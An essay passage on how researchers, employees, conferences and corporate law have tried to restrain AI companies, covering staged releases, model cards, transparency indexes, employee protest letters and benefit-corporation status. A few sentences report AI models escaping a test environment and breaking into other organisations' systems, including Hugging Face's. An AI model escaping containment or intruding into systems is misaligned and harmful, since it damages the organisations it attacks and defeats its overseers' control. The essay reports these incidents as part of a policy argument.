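A company that can sell its model without presenting it at a conference can also publish very little about it. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Outsiders could use 45 of the 95 only through an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines. Researchers studying these models depend on access that the company can charge for, limit or withdraw.

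Conferences may also be reluctant to turn companies away. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of industry research, cites an estimate that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as papers without them. This doesn't prove that company involvement makes a paper influential, since companies hire successful researchers and work on popular topics. Still, a conference that excluded companies would lose some of its best-known papers.

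Reputation is harder for a company to control than compute, money or talent, and outsiders can damage it with few resources. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems performed worse for women and for people with darker skin. They needed access to the products and a good set of test photographs, but not a data centre. Showing that a company had cut its safety testing short would be harder, because the evidence is inside the company.

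### Company money in universities

Academics who depend on companies for funding may find it harder to criticise them or refuse to work with them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched CVs, personal websites and other public records for the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the professors whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies, including 58% of those working on AI ethics.

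Four rich universities with close ties to the industry don't represent academia as a whole. Many professors also don't publish their funding, and those who do may differ from the rest. More importantly, the Abdallas measured who had received money, but not whether it changed what anyone wrote.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 39 that judged passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and no other factor Barnes and Bero tested, including the quality of the review, explained the conclusion. Showing the same thing for AI ethics would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, which the Abdallas did not attempt.

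The Brookings article argues that industry's dominance of AI research is a danger to the public, even though the MIT project behind it receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. In Times Higher Education's *Can the academy rein in Big Tech?* (2022), Kate Devlin, an AI researcher at King's College London, offers universities the modest advice to "look for strings" when working with industry.

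Funding can weaken a norm even if it never changes researchers' conclusions. A professor whose students run their experiments on a company's donated computing credits may write what she thinks about the company and still be unable to boycott it without disrupting their work. In Emerson's terms, she depends on the company more than it depends on her.

Such ties have become more common in at least one field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues, analysed 78,187 NLP publications and found that industry's presence among authors was steady for years, then grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, with a few companies responsible for most of it. However, readers can't tell from an author's employer who chose the research question, and a university researcher may gain as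 much from a joint paper as the company does.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, reports that about three-quarters of respondents to the NLP Community Metasurvey thought private firms had too much influence in guiding the field. The main analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, roughly one in twenty of those eligible. They were volunteers, and people who resent the companies may have been more likely to answer. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whether respondents would act on their concern.

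The same survey asked people to guess how others would answer, and some guesses were far off. Respondents expected nearly half of their colleagues to believe that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Such errors matter in Bicchieri's account of norms, because researchers might all be ready to refuse work with a company that skips testing, yet hold back because each wrongly thinks the others would not join in.

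### Why a few companies may agree more easily

Concentration may help companies restrain each other, even though it otherwise looks bad for community norms. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups often fail to get what all their members want because each member is tempted to free-ride. Small groups fail less often because each member receives a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when someone stops contributing.

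Suppose five equal companies agree to wait for their testers. Waiting costs each of them $3 billion, the rough figure used earlier. Each company's wait also makes an accident and a hasty law less likely, which is worth $10 billion (an invented figure) to the industry, or $2 billion to each company. A company that waits alone loses $1 billion. If all five wait, each gains $10 billion from the five waits and spends $3 billion on its own, so it ends up $7 billion better off.

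A company that secretly releases early while the others wait collects $8 billion, so it still has a reason to cheat. But if the others find out and stop waiting too, it gains nothing from the agreement, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

With fifty companies and the same total benefit, each wait is worth only $0.2 billion to each company. Each company still gains $7 billion if all fifty wait, but one that secretly cheats now gains $9.8 billion. The temptation to cheat has risen from $1 billion to $2.8 billion, and one cheat among fifty is harder to spot. This sketch leaves out the customers that an early release would take from the companies still waiting. Including them would increase the temptation in both cases.

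Stanford HAI's list for 2025 includes at least 15 companies, but fewer train the most compute-intensive models. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although about half of all notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. An agreement on the most compute-intensive models might therefore need only a few signatories at first.

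Olson's argument also requires that companies can see each other's breaches. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they can't see whether testing was finished by then unless the testers publish something, and companies have been disclosing less about their largest models. Concentration should therefore help most with norms about public acts, such as release dates, and least with norms about what happens inside a company during training.

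Olson noted that when competing firms jointly hold back what they sell, a firm outside the agreement can take the business they give up. The agreement may therefore need every significant seller, and the last to join can demand a lot in return. China produced 30 notable models in 2025, and the United States produced 50. American companies may find it easy to agree among themselves but still worry about losing business to Chinese competitors such as Alibaba.

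Even a successful agreement might not include what the community wanted. Five companies that can agree to wait for testers can also agree on a test that all of their models already pass. They have arguably converged on one practice that suits them without a formal agreement, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold technical details that outside researchers want. Concentration makes it easier for companies to adopt and keep a shared rule, but it also gives outsiders less say in what the rule is.

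### Spreading the resources

One remedy is public compute, meaning computing power that a government pays for and lets researchers use. In 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would also provide data and tools. That is about $433 million a year, almost exactly what Anthropic alone spent on compute in 2023. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the same quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, so the task force's six-year budget would have covered a little more than one day of it.

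Demand from academics is also hard to satisfy. Brookings reports that requests for the chips used in AI on Canada's long-running national computing platform rose 25-fold after 2013, and that the platform could recently meet only 20% of them. Public compute can itself depend on companies. The pilot for the American resource, which began in 2024, relied partly on computing and services donated by Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms.

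A public programme on this scale could fund a lot of testing, because examining a finished model takes far less compute than training one, but it won't produce a rival to the leading models. Brookings wants academics to have the resources both to build models in the public interest and to audit the most important commercial ones.

Independent models may also need less compute than the companies' budgets suggest. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It did so through careful selection of its training data. Matching a 2025 model on several tests is enough for many kinds of research, though it does not mean keeping up with the best models of late 2026.

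Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper way to spread resources. Researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut off a critic's access. But most capable open models come from companies, so outsiders still depend on a commercial decision to release the next version. Open models also trail the best closed ones, which limits what researchers can learn from them about the newest risks.

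The main objection to spreading resources, which follows from Olson's argument, is that it would increase the number of capable developers and therefore the number of parties to any agreement. Suppose a norm against releasing some dangerous capability fails if even one developer breaks it, and each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping it. With five developers, the chance that all of them keep it is about 77%. With fifty, it is about 8%. Real developers influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but additional developers would still make such a norm more fragile unless they were exceptionally reliable. Open models make this worse because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and any of them may remove its safeguards.

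For other norms the objection is much weaker. If one company out of fifty hides how well its hiring software treats women, the other forty-nine can still be honest, and a customer can choose one of them. Having more developers would give the community more alternatives to a company that behaves badly, which is what Emerson recommends.

Governments can also avoid much of the problem by funding testers instead of new developers. A well-equipped public testing laboratory would make breaches easier to see without adding another company that has to agree to wait. But the laboratory would need access to models before release, and as long as no law requires companies to provide it, the laboratory would have to ask them.

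## What researchers and employees have got companies to do

Like a testing laboratory that can only ask for access, researchers and employees have for years asked AI companies to delay releases, document their models, refuse weapons work and slow down. Companies have agreed to a fair number of these requests, though mostly when they had little to lose by agreeing.

### Holding models back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Until then, AI researchers had generally published their models so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters and following it with larger ones in May and August. It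 also worked with universities that were studying possible misuse. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Some researchers praised the caution, while others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. By August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had undone OpenAI's restraint by training and publishing their own copy of the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

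OpenAI never published GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2. It kept the model on its own machines and charged customers for access, saying this let it cut off abusers and helped pay for research. OpenAI was still holding models back, but by then this was also how it made money. Meta had less to gain from selling access. In February 2023 it offered its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version.

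Anthropic made a more expensive choice in 2026. In April it revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. This delay was longer than the one in the release example and is probably the best evidence that a developer will stage a release at real cost to itself.

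But the evidence comes from a chief executive defending his record, and the restraint soon stopped being voluntary. By late July, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models and releasing them selectively, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

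### Asking authors about harm

Conferences can set conditions for publication. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Nearly everyone complied in some form, because a paper at NeurIPS can make a young researcher's career.

Two studies then examined that year's statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample and found that the statements varied in how specific and how certain they were, and in whether they mentioned harms at all. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance about what a good statement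 contains. Authors write these statements when the research is finished and they want the paper accepted, so they have little reason to look hard for problems.

NeurIPS had already dropped the requirement by then. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they discussed possible negative effects. They may answer no and give a reason. ICML, another leading conference, later required impact statements too, but it provides a ready-made sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences, none of which the authors feel they need to highlight. Authors can comply by pasting in that sentence, without considering possible harms.

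Ethics review had somewhat more force. NeurIPS reviewers could refer worrying papers to specialists, and in 2020 the organisers rejected a handful on ethical grounds. Rejection is a real penalty for an academic, but not for a company that doesn't need to publish.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a simpler norm in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document released with a model. It describes what the model is for, which uses the developers advise against, how they tested it, and whether it performs worse for some groups of people.

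Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, built model cards into its pages, and the leading developers began to publish much longer versions, often called system cards, with their most important models. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. Developers may therefore gain users by documenting their models, which would help explain why the norm spread widely without enforcement.

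Large companies have been less reliable about publishing model cards when they were in a hurry. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI put Grok 4 on sale in July and published its card in August.

Writing a card costs a large company almost nothing, but having it ready on release day can mean delaying the release. Researchers and journalists complained in all three cases, and Google and xAI eventually published their cards. The criticism may have shortened the wait, but customers were already using the models before the cards came out.

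Google kept using model cards after two of the people who proposed them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left the company. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 of her colleagues signed a letter of protest, but Google did not bring her back, and it dismissed Mitchell two months later.

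### Scoring companies from outside

Academics can also try to embarrass companies into better conduct by publishing scores. In 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people use to build products. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. A developer earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

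For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents themselves, but they later began asking companies to report. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team invited 23 companies to take part that year. Seven wrote reports, and the team compiled six more. The researchers then sent the companies their provisional scores, considered their responses, and published the results in December.

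| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions are encouraging. All eight developers that appeared in both improved, by 19 points on average, and much of the improvement came from disclosing facts they had not previously made public. The gains were uneven, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI one.

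The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. These changes must explain some of the drop. But IBM scored 95 under the stricter criteria, the highest score in the Index's history, so a company that wanted to do well could. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. If that's right, AI companies have no norm of transparency in Bicchieri's sense, because they don't expect it of each other.

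Even the 2024 gains were only in disclosure. A company that pays its data workers badly can earn a point by publishing their wages, and raising those wages would not improve its score. Disclosure could still change companies' conduct if customers or journalists used the information, but the Index was not designed to detect such changes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. OpenAI led its risk-assessment category because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers, as the norm in the release example calls for. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But nobody has shown that companies changed their testing because of these grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral, which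 came last, complained that the method penalises open models.

The institute's reviewers also noted that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually moved away from their earlier bans on military uses of their models and sought defence partnerships. Employees had won the ban at Google.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2017, Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Most employees learned about it in early 2018. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned.

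At the start of June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, so employees got most, but not all, of what they had asked for.

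By the first test this was a clear success. Google also followed the rule, at least in leaving Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors such as Palantir, as one would expect from Reich's argument about single-company codes.

Evidence on the third test is mixed. Journalists put the original contract at around $9 million, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $130 billion, but according to leaked emails, managers hoped for much more business later. In October 2018, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract. Most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google may have given up only a small chance at the contract.

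The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google removed its whole list of forbidden applications. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to American defence or intelligence customers. The norm had held for more than six years, while Google's main AI rivals were either not seeking such work or not yet important, and it ended soon after they started to win contracts.

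Google's employees kept objecting, but management had become less afraid of them. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success.

In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

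### Two letters from OpenAI staff

The most powerful employee letter in the industry's history defended a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. Microsoft offered to hire all of the company's employees, and by Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By Wednesday he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

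OpenAI is among the clearest examples of staff swaying a board. The company depended largely on its employees, almost all of them were ready to leave, and they had somewhere to go. But they used this power against the board, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission before its profits.

The employees' motives were probably mixed. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees sincerely thought it was wrecking the company and therefore the mission. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Even if employees are seen as the community's representatives inside a company, they are likely to side with the company when their savings depend on it.

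A second letter, in June 2024, came from people with much less power. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about the dangers of advanced AI. Several of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. To give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
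3. To let staff discuss risks in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the first demand. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, drawing on documents, that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, though he believed refusing would lose him most of his family's wealth. Employees had not managed to get the policy changed privately, but within days of the article Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

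No leading company adopted all four commitments, but a 2025 California law on frontier AI took up part of the idea by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, and protects reports to the authorities or to managers, but not to newspapers. The letter therefore influenced legislation more than it directly changed companies.

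### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They make a single request, which is for Washington to back international work on ways of controlling the pace of AI development, through both technology and governance.

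The statement had 1,224 signatures within a day or so and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Andrew Trask compared an early count of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). These figures are rough, and senior people were much more likely to sign than staff overall.

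OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reports. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to arrange a pause later, not a pause now.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or human extinction. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because fewer people would have signed a blunter text. The Asilomar organisers made a similar compromise when they kept only principles that nine in ten participants supported.

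None of the three tests really applies to this statement, since the signatories asked nothing of their employers. Management helped to write the statement and signed it, so it put no pressure on them. It may still have been useful, because it showed each researcher who had privately wanted a slowdown that more than a thousand others, including people at rival companies, would say so under their own names. On Bicchieri's account, people need that kind of knowledge about each other before a norm can form.

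### A resignation and a denunciation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

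Coxon was in some ways a weak witness. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. But he was unusually credible about his motives, because he left two months before he would have had the right to keep any of his Anthropic shares. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

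Anthropic's official answer was more defensive. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In a television interview, Amodei insisted that Coxon had not been worried mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, according to Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026).

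A more substantial response followed within about a week. Amodei made proposals for slowing development and promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops to monitor safety practices. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this whether or not others did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

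For the norm in the release example, this is the most useful promise so far, because on-site evaluators could see whether testing had finished. It is uncertain how much credit Coxon deserves, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and more than a thousand employees had already expressed alarm. His resignation probably affected the timing of the promise more than its content. So far the promise passes only the first test. Its value will depend on whether evaluators can publish what they find, and on what the companies do when an evaluator asks for a delay.

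The next protest came from outside the companies, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's more specific charges that Anthropic had promoted self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

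The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several philosophers and mathematicians, and campaigners for a ban on advanced AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. This range makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also meant the signatories could agree only on what was wrong with Anthropic, not on what it should do. They ask people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power but make no specific demand of Anthropic.

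Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

Investors took little notice at first. The share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The company's value later fell towards $1 trillion, but so many things affect the price of a newly listed share that the fall is very weak evidence of the statement's effect.

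The signatories may also have discouraged companies from making promises by attacking the one that had promised most. They singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, which is fair if it has misled people. But xAI, which had failed the summer safety index, faced no comparable campaign, so executives at rival companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer to promise nothing.

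### When staff have leverage

The share of employees who join a protest does not explain very well whether it succeeds. Roughly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company signed the Maven letter, which ended a contract. About 4% of the staff at three leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and none of those companies had to do anything. At OpenAI in 2023, over 90% of the staff joined a protest.

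Google's employees demanded that the company leave Maven, which management could do by itself and anyone could verify. The contract was also worth far less to Google than the researchers it might lose by keeping it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned earlier in 2026 with a letter that PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* describes as having four footnotes and a poem at the end. Unlike the Google employees' demand, the letter gave the company little it could act on.

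Scarce skills also matter, but a company can usually survive the loss of any one person, so employees need to act together. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how fragile such cooperation can be. Suppose 100 engineers are each willing to sign a letter once enough colleagues have signed. The first needs no other signatures, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will sign. But if the second engineer needs two signatures instead of one, only the first will sign and the letter will fail, even though the engineers' opinions have hardly changed.

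Anything that makes signing safer or riskier can therefore have a disproportionate effect. Microsoft's job offer made signing safer for everyone at OpenAI in 2023, while Google's dismissals in 2024 presumably made the next protest riskier. Organisers can improve their chances by keeping names secret until enough people have signed.

Unvested shares make employees more cautious. Coxon gave up his after four months, but someone with several years of shares left to vest would lose far more by leaving. Vested shares may have the opposite effect, since a person who is already rich can afford to resign. But an employee who still holds them loses money if a protest damages the company.

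Confidentiality terms also weaken employees, by keeping outsiders from learning what they know. OpenAI was not the only company to use them. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's allegations that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in 2024 that some agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Even without such terms, an employee may have to reveal trade secrets to show that a company cut its testing short.

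AI systems are starting to weaken employees' threats to quit. Axios reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If AI agents also run most of the safety tests, fewer employees may know when someone has skipped one.

Growth has a similar effect. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, and many of the newer ones joined for reasons other than worries about AI. A dozen resignations would be about 0.2% of its staff.

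People who leave also lose whatever influence they had inside the company. Their departure may still matter a lot if they take their skills to a competitor or start one. Anthropic began that way in 2021, when seven employees left OpenAI, mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. They could then set their own rules, but they had added another company to the race to develop AI and needed investors to fund it.

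## Whether a company that answers to investors can bind itself

Anthropic's founders needed investors' money to set their own rules, and investors expect a return. A company that waits for its testers to finish bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't shareholders.

Suppose a wait costs the company $3 billion, the rough figure used earlier, and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage (both the chance and the damage are invented figures). The wait is then worth $10 billion to the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, even if courts make it pay out everything it has, so the wait is worth at most $1 billion to its shareholders. Directors who cared only about those shareholders would release the model without waiting.

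### When restraint is good business

Following the norm can still be profitable, most obviously when the people a failure would hurt are also the paying customers. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, contrasts xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and gains from a chatbot with few limits, with Anthropic, which has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. But a bank mostly wants protection from its own risks, such as leaked data and wrong answers. It gains little from a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and if that test takes three more months, the bank may be among those asking for the model now.

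Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders as well. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s after families sued it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. But courts act after the harm. Victims also have to show which company's model caused it, and that could be very hard after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

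An insurer could charge for risk in advance by offering a lower premium once testing is complete. But insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from catastrophic AI accidents. In late 2025, several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

Restraint may also help with hiring. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably contributed, but Anthropic was also the smaller company, and its shares could rise a lot in value.

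Founders who expect restraint to stop paying one day can try to write it into the company's legal form.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

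Benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who already want to show restraint. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports Gadinis's example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one. According to Gadinis, Delaware's Court of Chancery drew the same distinction in July 2026, when it ruled that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth.

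But directors are allowed, not required, to wait for the testers. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the board strikes the balance, so a member of the public harmed by the model cannot sue on those grounds. In a listed company, shareholders with $2 million of stock can sue, a threshold any large fund could meet. They would probably still lose, because courts accept an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have made it.

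A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. In Delaware, this takes board approval and a simple majority of shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status in 2024, and few people noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the status might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. The company's share sale in November still raised more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have liked the public purpose, or they may not have expected it to cost them much.

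Anthropic also decides how to measure its public benefit. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses itself under five headings it chose, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure such a benefit.

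### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In 2023 the board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not keep him out once the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and others asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, to intervene. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

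OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares in the new benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft received about 27%. Under conditions the attorneys general obtained, the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a release, so it could order the company to wait for its testers.

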